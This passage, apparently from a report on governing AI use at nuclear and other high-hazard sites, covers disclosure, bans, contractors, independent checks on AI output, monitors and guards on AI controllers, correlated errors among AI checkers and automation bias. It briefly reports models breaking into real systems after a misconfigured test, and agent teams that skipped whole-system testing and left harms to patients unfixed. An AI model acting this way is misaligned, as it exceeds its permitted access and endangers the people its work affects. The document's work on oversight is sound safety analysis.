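Some public bodies already publish something similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists its AI uses with their purpose and status. One entry from January 2026 covers tests of ChatGPT Enterprise and Google Gemini for drafting, summarising and organising non-sensitive information. That entry is specific enough for general office work, but a use that affects a relief valve needs the extra detail.

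The rule must also sort uses into free, conditional and banned according to how much harm an error could do. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for classifying uses of language models in systems engineering, and a site could also use the grades from its own risk assessments. At this site, anyone may ask an approved tool what "latent heat" means. The comparison in the register is a conditional use. Choosing the valve from an AI-supplied figure that nobody has calculated independently is banned, as is putting site drawings into a public chatbot. The assistant might be allowed to do the whole calculation for a pump that drains the car park, because an error there would do little harm.

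Alexander (2026), a safety researcher at the University of York, supports this kind of gradation in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*. Alexander thinks simple, low-risk uses need little oversight, but recommends great caution in hazard analysis. Hazard analysis, like writing licensing papers, is valuable for what engineers learn by doing it, and Alexander points out that nobody can judge from the finished document how well they learned it. Reviewers therefore need to be told whether a team or a model produced a list of hazards.

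Disclosure can tell readers which AI tools were used and roughly what they did. For example, in the acknowledgements of a report on using language models to interpret nuclear regulatory documents, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) states that its own AiVA tool and Microsoft Copilot helped to improve the wording. In a relief calculation, the disclosure should be next to the affected figure, and engineers should repeat it whenever they copy the figure into another document.

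If documents carry a warning even when AI has only corrected their punctuation, readers will learn to ignore the warnings. The site could limit disclosure to uses of AI that might have changed a figure, a requirement, a conclusion or an instruction. Spelling correction would then need no notice, but rewriting a maintenance step would, because new wording can change what the fitter does.

The site should store the prompt, the tool's version, the output and any standing instructions, such as those that experts wrote for the licensing tool Gordian. It can't rely on repeating the question later, because a language model may give a different answer.

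These records are most useful when somebody discovers a fault. Suppose the site has 400 relief valves and learns that one version of the assistant has been checking calculations against atmospheric-pressure data. If the records show that engineers used that version for 12 valves, rechecking them at half a day each takes 6 days. Without records, the engineers would have to spend 200 days rechecking all 400.

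A named person should approve each entry in the register. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends that an identifiable "AI governance officer" lead the team that manages AI risks, and encourages departments to keep a central log of those risks. Such an officer could run the register at a plant, but the approver for relief calculations should understand pressure relief and have the authority to refuse. An IT department can judge whether the assistant keeps data secure, but probably not whether it has used the right latent heat.

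Written policies also need to state whom they cover and when they expire. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at American defence nuclear sites, issued the directive *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It applies to the board's employees, contractors, consultants and interns. Its next scheduled review is in January 2031, which seems late for a technology that changes every few months. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024), an interim policy of the American aviation regulator, also covered contractors but was due to expire after a year. The FAA's parent department, the Department of Transportation (2026), issued an AI policy for all its personnel in July.

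These policies govern the regulators' own work, not how engineers at a plant may use AI. Britain's professional bodies are still discussing guidance for engineers. In 2025, an Engineering Council working group recommended that the council consider developing AI guidance for professional engineers. The Nuclear Institute's *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy*, an outline proposal, calls for guidance on using generative AI in technical documents and safety cases. It also envisages proportionally fewer people working on safety cases, which would make it more important to know which parts an AI had written.

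### Blocking, logging and detection

A company can block public AI services on its own network and computers. This stops some casual use and makes the rule clear to staff. The only Australian operator that reported no unauthorised use had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. But it could not block them on employees' own phones, and an interviewee at another operator pointed out that people can photograph their screens.

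More of the operators relied on monitoring software, which recorded visits to AI services and flagged uploads of sensitive data. At one operator, it raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Someone has to review those alerts, though most may be harmless.

The larger problem for safety is that such software checks for confidential data leaving the company, not for wrong numbers coming in, which are the danger to the vessel. The engineer can ask how much vapour a 3,000-kilowatt fire produces without mentioning the site, the vessel or the company, so the question probably won't trigger an alert. Several interviewees also judged how serious an incident was by whether customer or personal data had leaked. By that measure, a dangerous error in a relief calculation would not count as serious.

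AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a model wrote a passage, are a poor substitute for disclosure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports contain undisclosed AI text, and a detector flags 80 of them along with 5% of the other 900. Then 45 of the 125 flagged reports were flagged wrongly. People who guess from style can make the same mistake. Alexander used em dashes long before chatbots existed but now hesitates to, because some readers take them as a sign of AI.

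Even a perfect text detector would miss the error in the relief calculation, because the engineer wrote every word of the document and took only the number 8 from the chatbot.

Logs of the approved assistant are more helpful. If they show that engineers asked it 60 questions about relief calculations in a year but only 15 calculation sheets disclose its use, a manager can ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as several questions about one valve, or engineers may find the disclosure form confusing. The logs don't record the use of other tools.

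### Whether to ban AI outright

A complete ban on AI is easy to understand, and nobody has to decide whether a task falls into an approved category. It also protects confidential information, which a company may be unable to recover once an employee has uploaded it. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had put sensitive source code into a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). At a nuclear site, the information could include drawings that would help an attacker.

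The usual objection to bans is that they lead employees to hide their AI use. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* argues that employees without an approved service turn to unsanctioned ones, though DNV sells cyber security services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 67% of employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI reported behaviour such as uploading company information to public tools, compared with 33% where there was no policy. They suggest that bans may be ineffective.

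The comparison is weaker than it looks. Only about 6% of employees reported a ban, and some companies may have imposed one, as Samsung did, because staff were already uploading data. The survey also presents these behaviours as those of employees who use AI, and a ban changes which employees use it. Suppose two companies have 100 staff each. At the company without a policy, 60 people use AI and 20 of them upload company data, which is 33%. At the company with a ban, 15 people use AI and 10 of them upload data, which is 67%. The second company's rate is twice as high even though half as many of its staff upload data.

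Whether a ban reduces errors depends on how much use it stops. With the earlier invented figures, each hidden use adds an average of 0.025 undetected errors. If the site approves a tool and engineers disclose 160 of their 200 uses, 1.8 errors a year go undetected. If all remaining use under a ban is hidden, the ban leaves fewer errors only if it cuts the number of uses below 72, a fall of nearly two-thirds. This comparison leaves out the errors engineers make when working without AI, which would weaken the case for a ban, and the possibility that approval encourages more use, which would strengthen it.

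Bans also prevent companies from benefiting from AI. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, conclude that language models can substantially help engineers working on safety-critical systems but are a significant source of risk without safeguards. They warn against rejecting the models without good reason as well as relying on them too much. A ban can hurt some staff more than others. Some of the blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) had secretly used AI at companies that prohibited it, and were unwilling to give up the productivity it gave them. A company with a ban should at least consider exceptions for staff who use AI to overcome a disability.

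Official advice now mostly favours managing AI use over trying to eliminate it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September 2026 that organisations cannot block every AI tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The NCSC said they should set clear limits and talk openly with staff about the tools staff want. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* says some people hide their AI use because they fear looking lazy or less capable. It recommends making it safe for people to disclose their use and offering acceptable alternatives.

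Many of the Australian operators had taken this approach, usually by providing Microsoft Copilot. Their managers thought it reduced unauthorised use, but some continued, particularly where staff found the approved tool lacked something they needed. Staff had also formed habits before the policies were introduced. The operators' experience does not show whether fewer errors reached the plant, so the case for approved tools rests more on reasoning and experience than on a direct comparison with bans.

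People who report mistakes need protection because an engineer may be the only person who knows that a valve was sized using a chatbot's figure. If admitting it six months later means dismissal, an undersized valve will probably stay on the vessel. A site could promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, while still disciplining people who repeatedly conceal AI use or falsify records. According to BINDT's *Engineering Council updates whistleblowing guidance* (2025), the Council's general guidance also stresses that engineers should feel protected when they raise concerns. The Nuclear Institute proposes reporting channels for cases where an AI output conflicts with human judgement.

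Disclosing AI use must not create too much extra work. If it adds two days of checking, an engineer with a deadline has a reason to keep quiet. The site can remove that reason by requiring an independent calculation for every relief valve on a hazardous vessel, whether or not the engineer used AI. This costs more, but it also catches ordinary human errors and still works if an engineer lies about using AI.

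A high-hazard site would therefore do well to ban the use of public AI tools with site data, prohibit a short list of dangerous uses, and provide a good approved tool for other uses. A temporary total ban makes sense if the site has not yet assessed any tool. The ban should have a decision date, because some Australian interviewees described staff turning to public chatbots while they waited for an approved one.

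### Contractors and the intelligent customer

The rule has to extend to contractors, because an undersized valve is equally dangerous whoever sized it. A design firm's contract should require it to follow the site's rules on AI use and disclosure, keep the same records, and impose the same terms on its subcontractors. Software suppliers should have to give notice of model changes and let the site keep a new AI feature off until the site has assessed it. The UK government's toolkit prompts buyers to ask what third-party software a system contains and what the contract or licence terms are.

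ONR warns that dutyholders may face intellectual property disputes when they ask suppliers for evidence about AI components or training data. A supplier might reasonably refuse to hand over its training data but agree to provide test results and a record of changes. If it won't provide enough evidence for the intended use, the site should restrict that use or buy a different product.

The site can audit contractors, but an audit covers only a sample of their work. If a firm has secretly used AI in 10 of 100 calculations and the auditor picks 5 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 10 is about 42%. The auditor still has to recognise that AI was used. Asking the firm's engineer to explain where the latent heat value came from is likely to reveal more than asking for a signed statement that nobody used AI.

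The auditor must know that latent heat depends on pressure to judge the answer. Such knowledge is part of being what the nuclear industry calls an "intelligent customer", an organisation with enough in-house knowledge to decide what to buy, specify it and judge what the contractor delivers. A small site could hire a consultant to test the assistant, but it would still need an employee who could understand the results and reject the tool.

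ONR accepts that dutyholders may pass some governance work to suppliers, but legal accountability stays with the dutyholder. One practical reason is that only the dutyholder can bring all the relevant information together, and it has the authority to stop the plant. The AI supplier may not know that anyone used its model to size a relief valve, and the design firm may not know that the site has since changed the liquid in the vessel. If accountability moved with the contract, a company could also reduce its legal exposure by outsourcing the work it understood least.

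Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) states that engineers remain responsible for the final decision and that AI-assisted work must meet the same safety standards as other engineering work. An engineer who signs a relief calculation is therefore responsible for an error in it, but the dutyholder is also responsible for the deadline, the available tools and the review that failed to catch the error.

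## Technical checks that do not share the AI's errors

A check on a relief calculation protects the vessel only if it can catch the AI's errors. An independent check is made by a person or method that does not rely on the AI's output and is unlikely to share its errors. A second engineer who starts from the same wrong latent heat as the AI will choose the same undersized valve, even if the arithmetic is done carefully.

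### What independence is worth

Suppose an AI tool produces 10,000 outputs a year, of which 200 are wrong. If a checker misses 10% of errors, for reasons unrelated to what caused them, 20 of the 200 get through. But if half of the AI's errors fall in blind spots that the checker shares, perhaps because both use the same out-of-date valve data, the checker misses all 100 of those and 10% of the other 100, so 110 get through.

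More generally, if the checker is blind to a share s of the AI's errors and misses 10% of the rest, the number that get through is

200 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.1]

Even a small overlap of s = 10% lets 38 errors through, almost twice as many as with no overlap. When the overlap is large, greater accuracy on the other errors helps little. If half of the errors are in shared blind spots, cutting the miss rate on the rest from 10% to 1% only reduces the number that get through from 110 to 101. A cruder checker that misses 20% of errors but shares none of the AI's blind spots would let 40 through.

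This is a common-cause failure, like the alarm and shut-off that relied on one gauge. It is easy to overlook because the checker may have a good record on other work. The checker might catch 90% of people's mistakes but only 45% of this AI's. To find out, the site has to test it on errors the AI has actually made. Even that test will somewhat overstate the checker's performance, because it includes only errors that somebody found.

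### Separate programs with the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped the versions would fail independently. If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

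*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately from a single specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, including two tests in which eight failed. That total is about ten times what the paper's statistical model implies for independent failures.

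About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults were not confined to one university. Programmers had made mistakes at the same difficult points. Some, for example, overlooked one of the two ways three points on a straight line can form an angle. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision.

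Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. They had originally concluded that the method may improve reliability by less than the theory predicts, not that it never works. The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little work experience.

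In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 times would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

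Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure. The benefit was also uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the rest failed about 416 times on average, no better than the average single program.

A dutyholder probably cannot prove by testing that its own AI and checker almost never fail together because, as with the weld reader, ruling out rare failures takes too many trials. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

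Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers deliberately look for causes that could make several parts fail at once, and change the design to remove them. For an AI output, the equivalent is to list what the AI and the check have in common, such as input data, source documents, calculation method or training data. A check that measures something physical, or starts again from the original records, will usually share less with the AI than a check by another model.

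### One bad order to a valve

When AI controls equipment, the check has to work quickly, without waiting for someone to read a document. Bye describes a machine-learning controller that, once trained, worked perfectly on a chemical-industry tank that a conventional controller could not handle. Before using such a controller in a nuclear plant, Bye would want to limit its inputs and outputs, so that engineers could test it for exactly that use, and to have back-up safety systems in case it failed.

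A similar AI controller might set the flow of solvent into a tank that normally holds 360 cubic metres and overflows at 600. A process draws off 5 cubic metres a minute, so the AI should supply about 5. If it ordered 15 and nothing stopped it, the volume in the tank would rise by 10 cubic metres a minute and the tank would overflow in 24 minutes.

A guard is a simple program between the AI and the valve that blocks outputs outside fixed limits. This one caps the flow at 8 cubic metres a minute, so the level rises by only 3 a minute. The other layers then have more time to act:

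| Event | Time after the order, with the guard | Time without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor acts at 420 cubic metres | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Separate shut-off acts at 540 cubic metres | 60 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Tank overflows if neither works | 80 minutes | 24 minutes |

The guard cannot detect that 8 is also wrong. A cap of 5.5 would make the tank safer, but the AI could then barely refill it after heavy demand. Adelard recognises this conflict in safety-critical uses, where restrictions could become so strict that AI loses its advantage over conventional equipment.

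A monitor watches behaviour and triggers a safe response. Here it disconnects the AI when the level reaches 420 cubic metres, closes the inlet and alerts the operator. But it may be useless if it relies on the same gauge as the AI. The AI may have ordered more solvent because the gauge was stuck at 300, and the monitor would get the same reading. The monitor could instead check the gauge against the flow meters on the inlet and outlet pipes. With 8 cubic metres a minute going in and 5 coming out, the level should rise by 30 cubic metres in ten minutes. If the gauge has not moved, either the gauge or a flow meter is wrong.

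Conventional monitors cannot easily check whether some AI outputs are right. Adelard suggests that in these cases a simpler model that people can understand, such as a decision tree, could veto the main model's decisions. This may be reasonable where failure would do limited harm, but both models could still make the same mistake if they learned from the same faulty data.

If the monitor fails, the separate shut-off closes a second valve at 540 cubic metres. The shut-off has its own sensor, logic and power supply. It contains no AI, and the AI cannot change its trip level. The claim that the tank is safe can therefore rest on conventional equipment. Bye notes that designers traditionally protect safety systems of this kind with diverse equipment, analogue back-ups and formal methods. The nuclear industry has been wary of putting even ordinary digital technology in these systems, and Bye does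 not think the systems are ready for AI.

The AI's reliability still matters, because each bad order is another chance for the layers behind it to fail. Suppose the monitor misses 1 bad order in 20 and the shut-off fails 1 time in 100. If the AI gives one bad order a month, the tank will overflow about once in 170 years. With a conventional controller that gives one a year, the tank would overflow about once in 2,000 years.

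Closing the inlet puts the tank in a safe state, meaning it can stay that way without danger while people find out what went wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a similar approach on Swedish railways around Gothenburg, where two separately written programs controlled the signals. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so on the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the system that moved the wing's slats and flaps, and the crew relied on back-up procedures to land. In both cases, the comparison gave no protection if the programs agreed on a wrong answer.

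The last resort at the solvent tank is manual control. The operator needs a reading that does not come through the AI, a valve that works by hand and enough time to reach it. If the operator takes 25 minutes from the monitor's alert to check the reading and work the valve, they can prevent an overflow when the guard has worked and 60 minutes remain, but not when it has failed and only 18 remain. The site should time this response in drills, including at night, when fewer people are on duty.

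### Keeping language models away from safety decisions

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance that includes the fictional generator, nine agencies from seven countries warn against letting language models make safety decisions. They say AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

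The warning does not rule out using a model to advise the person who decides, but that may not be safe either. CISA and its partners warn that giving decision-makers false information can lead to unsafe operating conditions and damaged equipment. At the solvent tank, if a model wrongly reports that the gauge is faulty, an operator who trusts it might switch off a working monitor.

The agencies want operators to set thresholds at which a plant stops using AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also want operators to cover AI failures in their existing safety and emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Where AI actively controls equipment, the agencies recommend a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also want customers to be able to turn a supplier's AI features on or off.

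Another measure limits what an AI system can reach. The plant network should send data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back in. For example, a model that predicts when a solvent pump needs maintenance could receive readings through a one-way link and have no path to the valve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives a reason to enforce such limits through engineering rather than instructions. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real systems.

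Even with a one-way link, people can still act on the AI's wrong advice. If the maintenance model wrongly classifies the pump as healthy, a planner may cancel its inspection. The link protects the valve from direct interference, but the maintenance decision needs a separate check.

### Checking only the items the AI picks out

A good check can also be in the wrong place. In ONR's waste-sorting case, a gamma detector checks the items that the AI picks out. Two nuclear companies, Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, are considering the system to separate intermediate-level waste from the less radioactive low-level waste. They want to sort faster than the manual process while matching its record of sending no items down the wrong route, but the AI's detection performance is only about 80%.

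The gamma detector is partly independent of the AI because it responds to radiation, while the AI works from images. A dirty camera lens would therefore not affect both. But the detector can only correct mistakes about the items it receives.

For example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are intermediate-level waste, and the AI picks out 40 of them along with 30 low-level items. A perfect gamma detector that checks only the items the AI picked out would identify the 30 mistakes, and those items could be sent back. It would never check the 10 intermediate-level items that the AI missed. If everything the AI leaves behind goes to low-level disposal, those 10 go to the wrong place however sensitive the detector is.

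The companies could scan every item and treat it as intermediate-level if either the AI or the detector indicated that it was. If the detector missed 5% of intermediate-level items independently of the AI, both would miss an average of 0.5 of the 50 items. But scanning everything might slow the work, and the failures might not be independent. For example, a thick steel container could hide an item from the camera and shield its radiation from the detector.

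They could also reverse the task by having the AI pick out low-level items and sending everything else to the intermediate-level route. Suppose it wrongly picks out 10 of the 50 intermediate-level items. The detector checks all 10 and again lets an average of 0.5 through. If the AI also overlooks 20% of the 950 low-level items, 190 of them go to the more expensive route, so most of its errors raise costs instead of creating a hazard.

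ONR does not say where the items that the AI leaves behind would go or whether anything else would check them, though there may be another check, since it describes the system as part of a wider defence in depth. It also does not define "detection performance", which could mean the share of target items found or the share of all items classified correctly. It does not give the gamma detector's error rate or the number of items behind the manual process's perfect record. The number of items matters because finding no errors in 300 would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 1%. A perfect record over 30,000 items would be much stronger evidence that the process is reliable.

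A trial could measure both kinds of error, as ONR suggests, but only if the companies also examined waste that the AI had not picked out. Otherwise the trial, like the check, would miss waste that the AI should have picked out but didn't.

### Recalculating AI-made engineering work

Engineers already have ways to check a design that do not depend on who produced it. Bye argues that better design tools are no reason to change how engineers evaluate a design's safety.

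Engineers can check an AI's calculation by repeating it with a qualified code, which is a calculation program validated against experiments or known answers for a stated range of problems. For the relief valve, the engineer would take the vessel's size, contents and relief pressure from the original data sheets. The code would find the latent heat at that pressure, 300 kilojoules per kilogram, and calculate a flow of 10 kilograms a second. The chatbot's answer was 8, so the engineer would investigate. The site should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, because somebody facing a deadline may otherwise find a reason to ignore it.

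The inputs have to be independent too. If the engineer copies the chatbot's latent heat of 375 into the code, the code will also give 8, and the agreement will look like strong confirmation. The same can happen if a language model prepares the code's input file. A qualified code can also give a wrong answer outside its validated range, for example if it was validated only for pure liquids and the vessel contains a mixture.

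Rule-based validation, in which an ordinary program applies written rules to every entry, is useful when there are many numbers or procedures to check. For the petrol tank, a rule could require the empty space above the shut-off level to be at least the flow rate multiplied by the valve's closing time. The language model's answer of 5 cubic metres would fail because the rule requires 30. The program must take the closing time from the valve's test record, because the rule would accept 5 cubic metres if the program used the model's figure of thirty seconds.

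Other rules could catch earlier examples of AI error. One might require the top of a vessel's operating range to be below its safety limit. Another might require an isolation procedure to reconnect everything it disconnects, which would reveal the motor left off the shut-off valve. A program that applies such rules can check all 208 pages of a licensing document, so finding an isolated error does not depend on choosing the right page. But it finds only problems that somebody has written a rule for. It also needs data in a form it can read, and a language model used to extract the numbers from ordinary text may introduce new errors before the check begins.

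### Tracing claims to their sources

Some statements, such as a claim that a standard allows a certain type of valve, cannot be recalculated, but a reviewer can trace them to their source. The reviewer confirms that the source exists and is the current version, reads enough of it to see whether it supports the claim, and checks where its information came from. The trail should end at something like a measurement, a test record, a published standard or the judgement of a named engineer. If it ends at an earlier AI output, the claim still needs support.

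Software can quickly check that a cited document and version exist, but someone still has to read the cited passage, because a citation can be real without supporting the claim. At three minutes a claim, a document with 600 claims takes 30 hours, so a site might trace every claim that affects a safety function and only a sample of the rest.

To find omissions, the reviewer also has to work in the other direction. For the list of ways a petrol tank could overflow, the reviewer could start from the piping diagram and check that each inlet is on the list. This would reveal the missing second pipeline if the diagram was up to date.

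### What a machine-checked proof can guarantee

Software and control logic can sometimes be given a stronger check, a formal proof. Engineers state precisely what the program must do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that it always does so. A proof checker such as Lean then tests every step against fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof. An AI can therefore attempt a long, difficult proof without anyone having to trust its reasoning.

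For the software in the solvent tank's shut-off, the statement to be proved might be that whenever the sensor reads 540 cubic metres or more, the program signals the valve to close within one second. A valid proof covers every possible sequence of readings, including combinations nobody would think to test.

The proof does not show that the statement is what the plant needs. If 540 is too high for the valve to close in time, the program will meet its specification and the tank will still overflow. The statement may also omit a case, such as a failed sensor that sends no reading, and the program could then do nothing without violating the statement. The proof also does not cover a sensor that reads low or a valve that sticks, so inspection and testing are still needed for these faults.

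The danger grows if an AI also translates the requirement from English into the formal statement. It might write "more than 540" instead of "540 or more", or add an assumption that no real tank satisfies. Contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything. People who understand the tank should therefore write the statement or check it line by line. This is much easier than reading the proof because the statement may be only a few lines long. They can also insert a known fault, such as a program that never closes the valve, and check that the proof then fails.

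### Using another AI as the checker

A second AI model is often the cheapest checker. It can read a long document in minutes and look for problems that no written rule covers, but it is probably not an independent check.

Asking a model to review its own work is the weakest arrangement. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. The models were not told which model had written each answer and did not see the earlier conversation. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were, the models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. A model that reviews its own work in a new conversation is therefore still not an independent check.

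A model from another company is probably a better checker, but it may still share many of the first model's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the scores tended to be too high for models less accurate than the marker, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct.

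The models in that study are now old, and a multiple-choice test is unlike a review of a safety case, but newer studies have found similar problems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, and found that using different model families reduced the correlation between their errors but did not eliminate it. It also shows that if one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% if their errors are independent, and as many as 5% if their errors overlap completely.

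Adding more models may not help much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes. It also reports that AI verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers, though some specialised ones reject many correct answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge that grades work against a scoring guide. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, even at high effort. Some of these errors may reflect unwritten grading conventions or disagreements between the human raters, which would matter less in a calculation with one right answer.

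Some evidence suggests that different models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This is encouraging, but low overlap does not establish that the errors are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all the errors that either model makes, two models with independent errors would overlap by about 5% if each were wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time. Whether the reported overlap is consistent with independence therefore depends on the models' error rates.

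In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a leading model from another company raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models. The evidence is fairly weak because Song could not verify some of the records for the original model's reviews.

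### Teams of AI agents that check less

Suppliers can also build the checks into a team of AI agents, in which one agent plans the work, some do parts of it and others review those parts. Such a team may look like an engineering department with several layers of review. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent that used the same model.

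In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but meeting both goals was impossible. Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which meant about 16 more missed cases among the 28 test patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and much smaller for the remaining two.

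The agents' transcripts help to explain the gap. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own assignments. They were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, a system for recommending news articles, the gap was smaller and these behaviours explained it less clearly.

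Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a single agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models and deliberately set conflicting goals, so the figures do not predict how often a team would make an engineering mistake. They do show that a dutyholder should not treat the number of AI reviewers as a measure of safety. The safety lead improved the team's work, but it was not an independent check because it used the same model as the other agents.

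AI checkers can still be worth using as an extra search for errors before an independent check. In the original example, an AI checker that shares half of the first model's blind spots reduces 200 errors to 110. If an engineer then recalculates the results from the original data and misses 10% of the remaining errors, 11 get through, compared with 20 without the AI checker. But if the AI checker also wrongly questions 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs, somebody has to deal with 490 false alarms. The benefit also depends on the engineer checking as carefully as before. If knowing that an AI has already reviewed the work raises the engineer's miss rate from 10% to 20%, 22 errors get through, two more than without the AI checker.

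## Human review of AI output

An engineer who knows that an AI has already reviewed a document may check it less carefully. This is automation bias, and a site that ignores it can end up with engineers signing every document after very little review.

Suppose the site's assistant compares finished relief calculations with the company standard and lists any differences. One engineer has used the latent heat at atmospheric pressure, 375 kilojoules per kilogram, instead of the correct value, 300. The assistant lists only two missing references. A reviewer who would normally look up the latent heat sees the short list and signs off without checking the value. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, an engineer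 might change a correct 300 to 375 on the assistant's recommendation, even with the right data sheet open.

Errors of omission are harder to prevent than wrong advice because a reviewer can look up a stated figure but has no hint of where to look when a warning is missing.

### Experiments with an imperfect aid

Psychologists measured both errors long before language models existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They followed a target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button at certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on 6 others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

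Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. That would make the aid worth having for many jobs, but not at a plant where the unannounced events were the dangerous ones.

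A second experiment tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs were just as likely as the students working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) also reported this result. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. An "AI output verified" checkbox is therefore unlikely to prevent many errors, and a second signature may help less than managers expect.

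Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated cockpits. Their attempts to make some pilots more accountable had no significant effect on performance. When they re-examined the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had performed better. This is weaker evidence than the experimental result, because a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more. Self-reports can also mislead. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on nuclear safety review, reports that some pilots in the same research programme had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, and then did so in the simulator.

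### Why a more accurate tool can let more errors through

People learn from experience how much checking is worthwhile. A reviewer who has checked 150 outputs and found nothing wrong has some reason to skim the next one. Stein calls this "learned carelessness" and warns that an aid that is right 95% of the time may cause its worst failures after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

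Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 calculations and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 4 get through. A new version makes only 10 errors. A reviewer who checks 4 calculations a week now sees an error about once every six months, and the catch rate falls to 50%. As a result, 5 errors get through instead of 4, although a test of the tool alone would show an improvement. If the catch rate had fallen only to 70%, 3 errors would have got through and the new version would have been safer. The dutyholder can tell which has happened only by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch as well as how many the tool makes.

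### Doctors who receive wrong advice

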